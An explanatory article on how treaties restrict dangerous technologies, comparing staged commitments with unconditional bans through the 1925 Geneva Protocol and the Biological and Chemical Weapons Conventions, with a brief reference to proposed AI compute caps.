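# Treaties that restrict dangerous technologies: staged commitments and unconditional bans

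## How a treaty restricts a technology, and how its limits can stop binding

Treaties that restrict dangerous technologies are written agreements in which states accept legal limits on weapons, substances or techniques they regard as hazardous. They include arms control and disarmament treaties and some environmental ones. The limits differ in what they cover and how firmly they bind, as the treaties on poison gas illustrate. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of gas in war. But as Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it leaves states free to develop, produce and stockpile gas, and a state whose enemy breaks the Protocol may respond with gas of its own. In effect, a party promises only not to use gas first against another party. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a party promises never to use, make or keep gas, whatever its enemies do.

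States have restricted dangerous technologies in two broad ways. In a staged commitment, they begin with a narrow, weak or temporary restriction and intend to tighten it through later steps or agreements. In an unconditional ban, they accept a prohibition that binds each party in peace and war whatever other states do, although a party may still have a right to leave by giving notice. Both ideas have entered the debate on artificial intelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might one day relax a compute cap, an upper limit on the calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer may use to train an AI model. Other proposals would prohibit superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

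### What a treaty can restrict

A treaty may restrict a technology's use, possession, production, testing or scale. A ban on use alone lets states keep their existing stocks. A ban on possession requires a state to destroy what it has, and a ban on production stops it from making more. Production bans are difficult when the same materials have civilian uses. Zanders recounts that delegates at the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, faced this problem with toxic chemicals as early as 1920. A ban on testing lets a state keep its existing weapons but makes it harder to develop new designs with confidence. A limit on scale, such as a ceiling on the size of warships or a compute cap, leaves the technology lawful below a set threshold.

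Whether a treaty bans use, possession or production affects how much verification it needs. Verification is how parties check that others are complying. A gas attack usually has witnesses, but a hidden stockpile may have none, so a ban on possession depends on inspection in a way that a ban on use does not. However, a state that lawfully keeps a stockpile can break a ban on use almost at once. A ban on possession or production guards better against breakout, a fast move from compliance to possession of the forbidden capability before others can respond, but only if the others would notice the move.

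### How a treaty begins to bind, and how states add to it

Most of the general rules on these matters come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Many are defaults that apply where a treaty has no provision of its own. According to Zemanek, in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the International Court of Justice has referred to the Convention in several cases without examining whether the states before it were parties, and has held that some of its rules codify customary law. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them, and it can bind states that never joined the Convention.

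A treaty enters into force on whatever terms it sets, commonly after a certain number of states have ratified it, that is, formally confirmed their consent. If it sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent first. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. States that stay outside acquire no obligations from the treaty without their consent, which is a serious gap when the outsider is the state that the others fear most. If departures later bring the number of parties below the starting threshold, the treaty nonetheless continues. The reasoning, in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), was that the threshold is a condition for starting only, and that the remaining parties can end the treaty together or use any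 right they have to leave. (The Commission is the body of lawyers that prepared the Vienna Convention for the United Nations.)

Staged commitments often begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. A protocol is a separate agreement, usually attached to an earlier treaty, that adds obligations for the states that join it. This method's main weakness is that each step needs fresh consent. Unless the treaty provides for another procedure, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and the old text still governs their relations with any party that declines. Tightening a treaty several times can therefore split its members into groups with different duties.

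### Six ways a limit can lapse

| Route | What it is | Does the state remain a party? |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | A statement made on joining, by which a state limits what it accepts | Yes |
| Escape clause | A provision that lets a party depart from a limit in stated circumstances | Yes |
| Suspension | A temporary halt to a state's obligations | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Departure from the treaty, normally after a notice period | No |
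| Expiry | The end of the treaty on a date fixed in its text | No, and neither does anyone else |
| Another party's breach | A ground on which other parties may suspend or end the treaty | Yes, unless they end it |

A state can make a reservation only when it signs or joins a treaty. The Vienna Convention permits the reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only other kinds of reservation, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Zemanek notes that the Convention leaves unclear what happens to a reservation that fails this last test. Other parties may object, but twelve months without an objection counts as acceptance, and even if a state objects, the treaty still applies between the two states unless the objector definitely intends otherwise. If a treaty has only a few parties, and each consented only because the whole text would apply to all of them,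 every party must accept the reservation.

A reservation also applies in both directions. If state A reserves a freedom in its relations with B, B gains the same freedom towards A, while the full treaty still applies between C and D. A retaliation reservation, like those many states attached to the Geneva Protocol, frees a state from a ban in its relations with an enemy that breaks the ban first.

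An escape clause has a similar effect, but it is part of the treaty and available to every party that meets its conditions. The naval treaties of the 1930s contained an escalator clause, which let a party exceed a limit when another state's warship construction threatened that party's security.

A withdrawal clause lets a party leave a treaty after a notice period, often only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which a notice period of four months would fall at the 28th percentile, so most of them require longer. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only with the consent of all the others, unless the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In those cases, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. The International Law Commission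 preferred a long period to protect the remaining states. The exception based on the nature of the treaty was not in the Commission's draft and appeared only in the final text of 1969.

Suspending a treaty likewise requires either a provision in the treaty or the consent of all the parties. However, two or more parties may agree to suspend provisions between themselves if this harms neither the other parties' rights nor the purpose of the treaty.

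Some agreements contain a relaxation condition, which loosens or ends their limits once it is met. Finke classifies a fixed end date as one simple kind. Conditions that end a limit once the technology has become safe appear to be much rarer. Finke surveyed the exit terms of a range of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

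### Breach and changed circumstances

A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty that the Vienna Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may respond by ending or suspending it. With more parties, there are three possible responses:

- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the violator or for everyone.
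- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party may suspend the treaty for itself if a breach by one state radically changes the position of every other.

A cap on arms among rivals could well meet this last test, because a state that keeps to the cap falls behind when a rival exceeds it, whether or not the rival has singled that state out.

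The Convention makes an exception for provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character, particularly those that prohibit reprisals against protected persons, and one party's breach does not release the others from these provisions. It is not always obvious whether a weapons ban is such a provision. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the exception would "probably" cover the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. He also points out that a state outside a treaty cannot breach it, so its conduct does not release the parties on this ground.

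The last important general excuse is a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. These conditions are so strict that, as Kolb observes, no international tribunal has found them satisfied since the Convention entered into force. Lawyers disagree about what counts as unforeseen. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argues that any state joining a ban on a weapon of war could have foreseen that it might one day fight a war. For Kolb, the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, which is harder to prove against a state.

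States have little room for excuses beyond these. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* concludes from the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case that the legal doctrines a state can use to escape a treaty are those in the Vienna Convention. To use one, a state must normally notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement.

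### When war breaks out

The Vienna Convention does not settle how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. In 1817 a British admiralty court held that treaty obligations are "dissipated by the first hostility", but the law has since moved far from that position. The fullest statement of the modern law is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011). Its central rule is that an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. The Commission chose not to adopt a presumption that treaties continue, because it was not sure that existing law went so far.

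The articles set out steps for deciding whether a treaty continues to operate during an armed conflict. If the treaty has a provision on its operation in wartime, that provision applies. If not, lawyers interpret the text by the usual rules. If the answer is still uncertain, they consider the nature of the treaty, including its subject and number of parties, and the scale and duration of the conflict. An annex lists types of treaty that are likely to continue, including treaties on the law of armed conflict, multilateral law-making treaties and environmental treaties. The annex does not list arms control treaties separately, so an arms limit would have to fit one of the other categories.

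The articles also distinguish between attacker and victim. As Caflisch explains in *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that applying it is incompatible with that defence, whereas an aggressor may not end or suspend a treaty because of the war if it would benefit from doing so. This could loosen a weapons limit when the victim of an attack most wants to be free of it. Drafters who want a ban to hold in war therefore have good reason to say so in the text, which the International Law Commission thought worth encouraging. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission's page *Effects of armed conflicts on treaties*, last updated in July 2015, lists no convention based on them.

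### Two meanings of "unconditional"

A ban may be unconditional because it binds a party whatever other states do, or because no party can ever leave it. Most bans called unconditional are of the first kind and still allow withdrawal. The 1997 mine ban treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", wording that its drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* calls the commitment unconditional while arguing about states that are leaving it. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) calls the withdrawals of five states "harmful, albeit lawful", but treats Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty during a war as unlawful. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that its parties also affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. Kolb agrees that Ukraine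 could not suspend it with immediate effect, though he thinks an argument from changed circumstances remains open, if doubtful.

Treaties also vary in how hard they are to leave. Under the mine ban treaty, a state at war when its notice period ends cannot leave until the war is over. The United Nations Charter, which Finke gives as an example of an agreement without termination conditions, has no exit clause, though even such a treaty can end if all its parties consent. A treaty rule that has also become customary law is probably the closest thing to a ban that no state can leave, because the customary duty survives withdrawal from the treaty. The text of the Geneva Protocol is rather weak, but Zanders reports that most countries and legal scholars now regard it as customary law.

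Finally, a rule can be unconditional while its implementation is staged. The mine ban treaty prohibits use as soon as it binds a state, but it also requires parties to destroy their stockpiles and clear mined areas, which no government with large stocks or minefields could finish on the day it joined. The ban is still not a staged commitment in the sense used above, because the state may not use or produce mines while it disposes of those it already has. Under a staged commitment, a state may lawfully continue some of the activity that the treaty is meant to end until the next step takes effect.

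## The 1925 Geneva Protocol: a ban on using poison gas that left room for retaliation

States had already banned poison gas before they negotiated the Geneva Protocol. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague produced a declaration against projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases, and a second conference prohibited poison and poisoned weapons in 1907. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which the 1899 declaration did not cover, and both sides went on to use gas widely until the end of the war. According to a summary of the Protocol by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, gas caused more than 100,000 deaths and more than one million casualties.

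### Why the negotiators banned only use

The war turned the public against gas, but it did not persuade governments that they could control it. When Britain raised the matter at the League of Nations in July 1920, it went to a commission of military officers. According to Zanders, the officers concluded that gas was cruel, but no crueller than certain other methods of war if used only against combatants. They also thought that limiting peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. Many civilian delegates were equally reluctant to write a new rule of war. Some believed that the League existed to abolish war and should not waste effort on regulating it, a view that Norway's delegate still held in 1925.

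The United States, which never joined the League, got further at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee there again found it impossible to restrict the manufacture of gases that had growing civilian uses, and thought the only practical limit was a ban on using gas against cities. The American delegation disagreed. One of its members, the former secretary of state Elihu Root, drafted a ban on all use of gas in war, and the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed it as Article 5 of a treaty that also regulated submarines. All five had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. France objected to the submarine rules and never ratified it, so the gas ban never came into force.

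No general treaty against gas was therefore in operation when the League opened a conference on the arms trade in Geneva in May 1925. Theodore Burton, the head of the American delegation, proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. Delegates soon ran into what is now called the dual-use problem, which the League had also met in 1920. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) quotes General de Marinis of Italy, who reported for the conference's military committee that peaceful industries used all the materials of chemical warfare every day. A Columbia University chemist had advised that factories could switch to making war gases "almost overnight".

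An export ban would also have been unequal, because states with large chemical industries could still have made gas while other states could no longer have bought it. Most delegates concluded that trade restrictions had little value until every state agreed not to use gas. Without that agreement, a state that could not import gas would have to build its own industry for defence. The military committee wanted to leave a ban on use to a special conference. On 5 June the Swiss delegate objected to the delay, and Burton then suggested taking the gas article from the Washington treaty and opening it to all states. The delegates settled the final text five days later.

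Poland secured an amendment extending the ban to bacteriological weapons. Its representative, General Sosnkowski, argued that a state could produce them cheaply and in complete secrecy, and that no army could confine an epidemic to the enemy. The American delegation had no instructions on the subject but accepted the amendment at once.

The ban on use was thus partly a fallback, since it was the only proposed rule that did not require anyone to distinguish a pharmaceutical plant from a gas factory. But many delegates also saw it as a precondition for stricter rules, and several wanted to discuss limits on production at a later disarmament conference. In this sense the Protocol was the first step of a staged commitment, although its text sets no timetable and does not require further negotiation.

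### What the text commits a party to

The preamble describes the forbidden weapons, condemning the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of analogous liquids, materials and devices. In the one-sentence operative paragraph, states that have not already joined a treaty against gas "accept this prohibition". All parties agree to extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare" and "agree to be bound as between themselves".

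The preamble says that most of the world's powers had already accepted the prohibition by treaty. But the delegates' legal committee had been unable to agree that international law prohibited gas at all, which was one reason for writing a separate instrument. The preamble also states the aim of a rule "universally accepted as a part of International Law", but the operative sentence creates duties only among the states that join.

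That restriction comes from the phrase "as between themselves", which closely follows Root's draft of 1922. Zanders reads it as making the Protocol a contract, so that a party owes nothing to a state that has not joined, and a party attacked in breach of the agreement may reply with the same weapons. The wording supports the first point more directly, because a promise among parties does not extend to outsiders, while the sentence does not mention breach. The right to retaliate depends on treating the Protocol as an exchange of promises in which one side's breach releases the other. Delegates knew that some governments would insist on this right. The Turkish representative, Colonel Mehmed Tevfik, had told the conference that a state attacked with gas should be free to use it too, "if only as a legitimate means of defence".

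Governments also disagreed for decades about what the words "or other gases" covered. Britain said in 1930 that they included tear gas. When American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, the United States argued that the Protocol applied to neither. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution stating that the ban covered all chemical and biological agents in war. A year later Britain exempted CS, the tear gas that the Americans were using, arguing that it was not harmful to humans. The treaty had no procedure for settling such disagreements, so in practice each government relied on its own reading.

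### France's reservation and the promise not to strike first

France was the first state to ratify, in May 1926, and it attached a reservation with two parts. It regarded the Protocol as binding only in its relations with other parties, and it would cease to be bound towards any enemy whose armed forces, or whose allies' armed forces, failed to observe the ban. The first part repeats what the Protocol's phrase "as between themselves" already implies, while the second makes explicit a right to retaliate that could otherwise only be inferred.

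The reference to allies broadens the condition. If France is at war with two allied states, both parties to the Protocol, and only one of them uses gas, France may use gas against both. The reservation also does not limit a reply to the scale of the original attack.

Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined on similar terms. The Netherlands kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but gave up using biological weapons against other parties in all situations, and the United States did the same when it ratified in 1975. Germany, Switzerland and Mexico made no reservation. If Zanders is right that the Protocol is a contract, however, they too could have replied to a gas attack in kind, so joining without a reservation made less difference than it seems. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a reference page on the treaty, concludes that the reservations and the Protocol's contractual nature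 together made it a no-first-use agreement.

A party that had made France's reservation and obeyed the Protocol to the letter could therefore still do all of the following:

- develop, manufacture, trade and stockpile chemical and biological weapons;
- use them against an enemy that had used them first, or whose ally had;
- use them first against a state that had not joined, or against a colony or insurgent group that was not recognised as a state;
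- use them in a civil war, which the Protocol implicitly leaves out.

The last two gaps mattered to governments with empires. Arms Control Law recounts that Spain used chemical agents against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927. Spain did not join the Protocol until 1929, but joining earlier would probably not have made those attacks a breach. The customary ban now binds states outside the treaty, and many lawyers think it also covers civil wars, though others disagree.

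### The record from 1925 to 1988

Whether a gas attack violated the Protocol depends first on which states had joined by the time of the attack. The dates in the table come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*.

| Use of gas | Attacker joined | Target joined | Did the Protocol prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | April 1928 | October 1935 | Yes |
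| Japan in China, from the late 1930s | May 1970 | August 1929 | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | September 1931 | November 1929 | Yes |
| Iraq against Kurdish civilians, 1988 | September 1931 | Not a state | Probably not |

Italy's use of mustard gas against Ethiopia, which had no gas to retaliate with, was the plainest violation of the Protocol. Italian troops invaded on 3 October 1935, and Ethiopia became a party on 7 October, before the gas attacks began. Italy had joined without a reservation and Ethiopia had not used gas, so none of the Protocol's exceptions applied.

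Japan, by contrast, had signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so it had no treaty obligation towards China, even though China was a party. Only customary law could have prohibited Japan from using gas there. The United States believed that the ban on first use had become customary law by 1943, but Japan had begun using gas in China some years earlier. In the late 1930s, it was far from settled whether the ban was part of customary law.

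Iraq and Iran had both been parties to the Protocol for about fifty years when they went to war in 1980. Iraq had reserved a right to retaliate, but this could have justified its gas attacks only if Iran had used gas first. Iraqi chemical weapons killed or injured some 100,000 Iranian soldiers. In 1988 Iraqi forces also gassed Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja. That attack, the best-known chemical massacre of the period, probably fell outside the Protocol, which does not clearly cover a government's attacks on its own population.

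The war with Iran led to a remedy for one of the Protocol's main weaknesses. Since 1925, no body had had the standing task of investigating alleged gas attacks, and an accused government could deny the charge or claim that its enemy had started it. Zanders traces the UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism to 1987, when the Protocol supplied the legal basis for examining allegations from the war. The General Assembly and the Security Council then adopted resolutions to establish it. The mechanism allows the Secretary-General to send experts to find out whether someone has used chemical or biological weapons. It does not inspect stockpiles or punish violators, and it came too late to stop the attacks on Iran. It still exists, and a yearbook from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists how many experts and laboratories states had nominated for it up to 2024.

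### Why the armies in Europe held back in the Second World War

The Protocol's apparent success is that no major power in Europe used gas as a regular weapon against another between 1939 and 1945. Both sides had gas, and Germany had developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything used in 1918. German forces did use toxic smoke or gas against Soviet soldiers and civilians sheltering underground at Odesa, Sevastopol and the Adzhimushkay quarry in Crimea.

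One explanation is that governments respected the legal norm against gas. Germany, Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union were parties to the Protocol. The United States was not, yet President Roosevelt declared in June 1943 that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons. But law and humane feeling probably did not restrain the German government, which broke many other treaties and was murdering civilians with gas in extermination camps. Italy had violated the Protocol only a few years earlier.

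Fear of retaliation fits the pattern better. Italy used gas against Ethiopians, who could not retaliate with gas, but not against British forces, who could. Japan used it in China but not as a regular weapon against the Americans. The Protocol bound Italy towards both Ethiopia and Britain, and bound Japan towards neither China nor the United States, but each attacker's two enemies differed in their ability to respond. Roosevelt's 1943 statement, the clearest official appeal to the norm, also promised retaliation in kind.

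Fear of retaliation only partly explains why neither side used gas. By early 1945 the German government had little left to lose, and the Allies had less reason to worry about a German reply, yet both still held back. Military unreadiness and dislike of the weapon may help explain this. Gas depends on the weather, burdens an army with protective equipment and contaminates ground that its own troops may need to cross, so it did not appeal to commanders who hoped to advance quickly. The share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the war, according to Arms Control Law, but many of those states had no army trained and supplied for gas warfare. Not all soldiers disliked gas, and the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service had lobbied hard against ratification of the Protocol.

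On balance, fear of retaliation best explains which enemies were spared. The norm against gas probably worked more indirectly. It gave governments a simple rule, no gas at all, which was easier to recognise and observe than a limit on particular gases or targets. It may also have discouraged armies from planning to use a weapon their governments had publicly renounced. If so, the Protocol caused some of their unreadiness for gas warfare. This is plausible but hard to test, because the same armies also had military reasons to neglect gas.

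### Did the exception hollow out the ban?

Critics of the exception can point out that states needed gas to use their right to retaliate. The exception therefore gave every party a lawful reason to keep gas, and each stockpile gave neighbouring states a reason to build their own. States prepared for chemical war without breaking the ban. The exception also favoured stronger states such as Britain, which could deter a gas attack by threatening to respond in kind, over states such as Ethiopia, which had to rely on Italy's promise not to use gas. Until 1987, there was no established mechanism to investigate, so a government that wanted to use gas could have claimed to be retaliating for an attack that never happened.

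One argument for the exception allowing retaliation is that states would not have accepted a stricter ban in 1925. Several delegations feared Soviet Russia, which had stayed away from the conference, and smaller countries feared any neighbour with a large chemical industry. A promise never to use gas, even after a gas attack, would have required these governments to trust their enemies without inspections. With the exception, France and the Soviet Union had joined by 1928 and Britain by 1930. The exception also kept the threat of retaliation lawful, and fear of retaliation may have restrained armies in the Second World War.

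The need for the exception is less certain. Germany and Italy joined without a reservation, though they may have assumed that the contractual wording protected them anyway. The exception was also not enough to win over the United States. The NTI summary records that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the Protocol in the 1920s, but that lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry kept it from a vote. When President Nixon resubmitted it in 1970 with a right to retaliate, a dispute over tear gas and herbicides held it up. The Senate approved the Protocol only in December 1974, after the Ford administration promised to renounce first use of both, with some exceptions, as a matter of national policy.

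The record of violations is another reason not to blame the exception for too much. Italy and Iraq used gas against parties that had not used it first, so the right to retaliate did not excuse them. Japan was not a party to the protocol. A stricter promise would not have helped Ethiopia or Iran, which needed someone to establish the facts quickly and punish the attacker. The exception probably did the most harm by helping to justify stockpiles, which made later violations easier and which governments did not agree to eliminate until the 1990s.

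### The withdrawal of reservations

States have since removed much of the exception by withdrawing their reservations. Ireland did so in 1972 and Australia in 1986, and others followed in the 1990s, including France in 1996. They withdrew mainly because two later treaties ban possession of biological and chemical weapons, and a government could hardly join those treaties while reserving a right to retaliate with such weapons. The United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004) reports that Britain withdrew all its remaining reservations on 20 December 2002. Portugal did the same three days later, and South Korea had withdrawn part of its reservation that September.

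Withdrawals of reservations then slowed. A United Nations note of 2016 under the same title reported none since the General Assembly's previous resolution on the subject. In December 2024 the General Assembly again called on the remaining states to withdraw their reservations, by 181 votes to none with two abstentions. Membership of the Protocol has continued to grow. Zanders counted 146 parties in April 2025, and Honduras and Andorra have joined since, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

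NTI lists 23 states as still keeping a reservation, including China, India, Iraq, Israel, North Korea, Syria and the United States. The list is undated and NTI no longer updates the page, so it may miss later withdrawals. Some of the 23 have withdrawn part of their original reservation. All 23 except Israel and North Korea are now parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to retaliate with chemical weapons even if their reservation to the Protocol allows it.

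## The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions: bans that hold in all circumstances

The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but allowed its parties to make and keep them. Two later conventions also ban making and keeping them, each for an entire class of weapon, in peace and war. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Only the chemical convention has inspectors to check that states comply.

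### Why biological weapons came first

Disarmament talks in the 1960s usually treated biological and chemical weapons together. In July 1969 Britain proposed a convention on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies objected that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain, pointing out that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and that many states kept them to deter a chemical attack or respond to one. Those states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were disarming too, and nobody had agreed on how to provide it.

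Biological weapons were easier to ban than chemical weapons because governments expected to lose little by giving them up. An infectious agent takes days to act, depends on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own troops. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile without waiting for a treaty, but he kept chemical weapons for retaliation. In March 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons and proposed its own draft. The negotiators finished the text that year and included no inspections.

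Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention was the concession to states that had wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons together. In NTI's text of the convention, each party affirms the objective of prohibiting chemical weapons and undertakes to continue negotiations "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on banning and destroying them. Article XII, which Pearson quotes in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, required a conference five years after entry into force to review those negotiations too.

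A government could meet this duty without ever agreeing to anything, and Article IX set no deadline. The chemical talks lasted two decades, and the United States resumed producing chemical weapons in 1987 while they were under way. Iraq's gas attacks and the end of the Cold War probably did more than Article IX to conclude the talks. Still, Article IX gave governments that wanted a chemical ban a legal promise to invoke, and the preamble of the 1993 convention refers to it. The two treaties resemble a staged commitment, in which states fully banned biological weapons, which they valued less than chemical ones, and promised to negotiate about the latter.

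### What "never" rules out

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* uses the words "never under any circumstances" and also bans using chemical weapons, making military preparations to use them, and helping anyone else do what the treaty prohibits.

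This wording removes the right to retaliate in kind that the Protocol had left open, because a state must keep its promise even after an enemy has broken the same one. The ban on possession also prevents such retaliation in practice, since a state that obeys it has no banned weapons to use. A victim may still respond with conventional weapons, complain to the UN Security Council or give notice that it is leaving the treaty.

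The United States accepted an unconditional ban late in the chemical negotiations. It had wanted to keep two per cent of its stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined, and to keep the right to retaliate in the meantime. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up both demands. If he had not, the Convention would have relaxed the ban for the states with the largest arsenals and given other governments a reason to ask for the same.

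Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use. The drafters left use to the Geneva Protocol, under which many states still reserved the right to retaliate with such weapons. NTI notes that the 1996 review conference reaffirmed that the Convention nonetheless covers use. The argument is that nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

Both treaties also deal with the dual-use problem that had defeated negotiators in the 1920s. They define the forbidden weapons by purpose, which is known as the general purpose criterion. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the meetings in Geneva, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the biological convention prohibits everything relevant to it unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine,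 but only as much as the tests require. The rule also covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered, so states do not have to amend the treaty whenever the science changes. Its weakness is that an inspector has to judge intentions as well as materials. The chemical convention reduces this difficulty by setting quantity limits, which the biological convention does not have. For example, a state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, including those it keeps for research into protection.

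### Leaving the treaties, and joining them on conditions

Both treaties nonetheless allow a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The biological convention requires three months' notice, and the chemical convention requires 90 days'. The withdrawing state must explain the events to the other parties and the Security Council, but none of them can reject the explanation. Three months is a short warning because a modern pharmaceutical or chemical industry could begin making weapons within that time.

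No state has withdrawn from either treaty. Under the text of the chemical convention, withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under other international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol. A former party could therefore rebuild a stockpile but would still have no right to use gas first.

The biological convention has no rule about reservations, so general treaty law applies. The chemical convention prohibits reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with its object and purpose. A government therefore cannot join the chemical convention and reserve a right to retaliate, as France did with the Geneva Protocol in 1926. Congress restricted inspections in the United States without a formal reservation. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to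 take samples out of the country for analysis.

### A complete ban with a ten-year timetable

A state could no longer make, acquire or use chemical weapons from the day the Chemical Weapons Convention bound it, but it could not destroy its existing weapons immediately. The United States and Russia together held more than 65,000 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it inside ageing shells and rockets. The Convention therefore allowed a state to keep declared weapons under inspection while it destroyed them on a fixed schedule. This is the clearest example of states carrying out an unconditional rule in stages.

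The destruction schedule is in an annex on verification, and the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* confirms that the annexes are as binding on states as the articles. The schedule divides weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers those based on the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. States had ten years from the Convention's entry into force in April 1997 to destroy these, with interim deadlines for destroying minimum shares. They had five years to destroy Category 2 (weapons based on other chemicals) and Category 3 (unfilled munitions and related equipment).

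| Share of Category 1 weapons destroyed | Original deadline | Reached by the United States | Reached by Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | 1997 | 2003 |
| 20% | April 2002 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 45% | April 2004 | 2007 | 2009 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 | September 2017 |

The low early percentages gave states time to build and test destruction plants. They also protected rivals, because neither had to disarm far ahead of the other. The drafters tried to stop governments from meeting the percentages only on paper. In binary weapons, for example, two less toxic components mix to form the agent after firing. Under the rules in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, a state must count the key component as the full quantity of agent it could produce, so a government cannot understate its arsenal by declaring only the finished agent.

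The Chemical Weapons Convention let states request extensions to the deadline for destroying their stockpiles, but set an absolute limit of 15 years after it took effect, or April 2012. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed it. In Russia the main obstacle was money, and foreign governments paid for part of the work. In the United States, residents near the storage sites opposed incinerators, and Congress ordered the army to find other methods for the depots in Kentucky and Colorado. In 2011, when it was clear that the three states would miss the limit, the Convention's members voted 101 to 1 to let them continue under closer reporting, with Iran casting the only vote against.

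On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with sarin. This completed the destruction of all stockpiles declared by members, more than 72,000 tonnes. The figure excludes munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War and is still clearing. Two of the largest holders missed the final deadline and suffered no penalty. But inspectors watched the plants throughout, so other governments could tell a slow programme from a fraudulent one and had little reason to stop destroying their own weapons. Without inspections, the American delay of 16 years might have looked like an attempt to keep the arsenal.

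The biological convention's schedule was much simpler, and nobody had the task of checking whether states met it. According to NTI, they had to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the convention's entry into force.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for the biological convention's membership records, committed the largest known violation. In the early 1970s, around the time they signed the convention, Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons research and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

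In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter under the Convention's consultation provision but could not compel the Soviet government to admit investigators. Western governments did not learn the programme's real scale until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it ended. Russia has never published a full account, and the US government still accuses it of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

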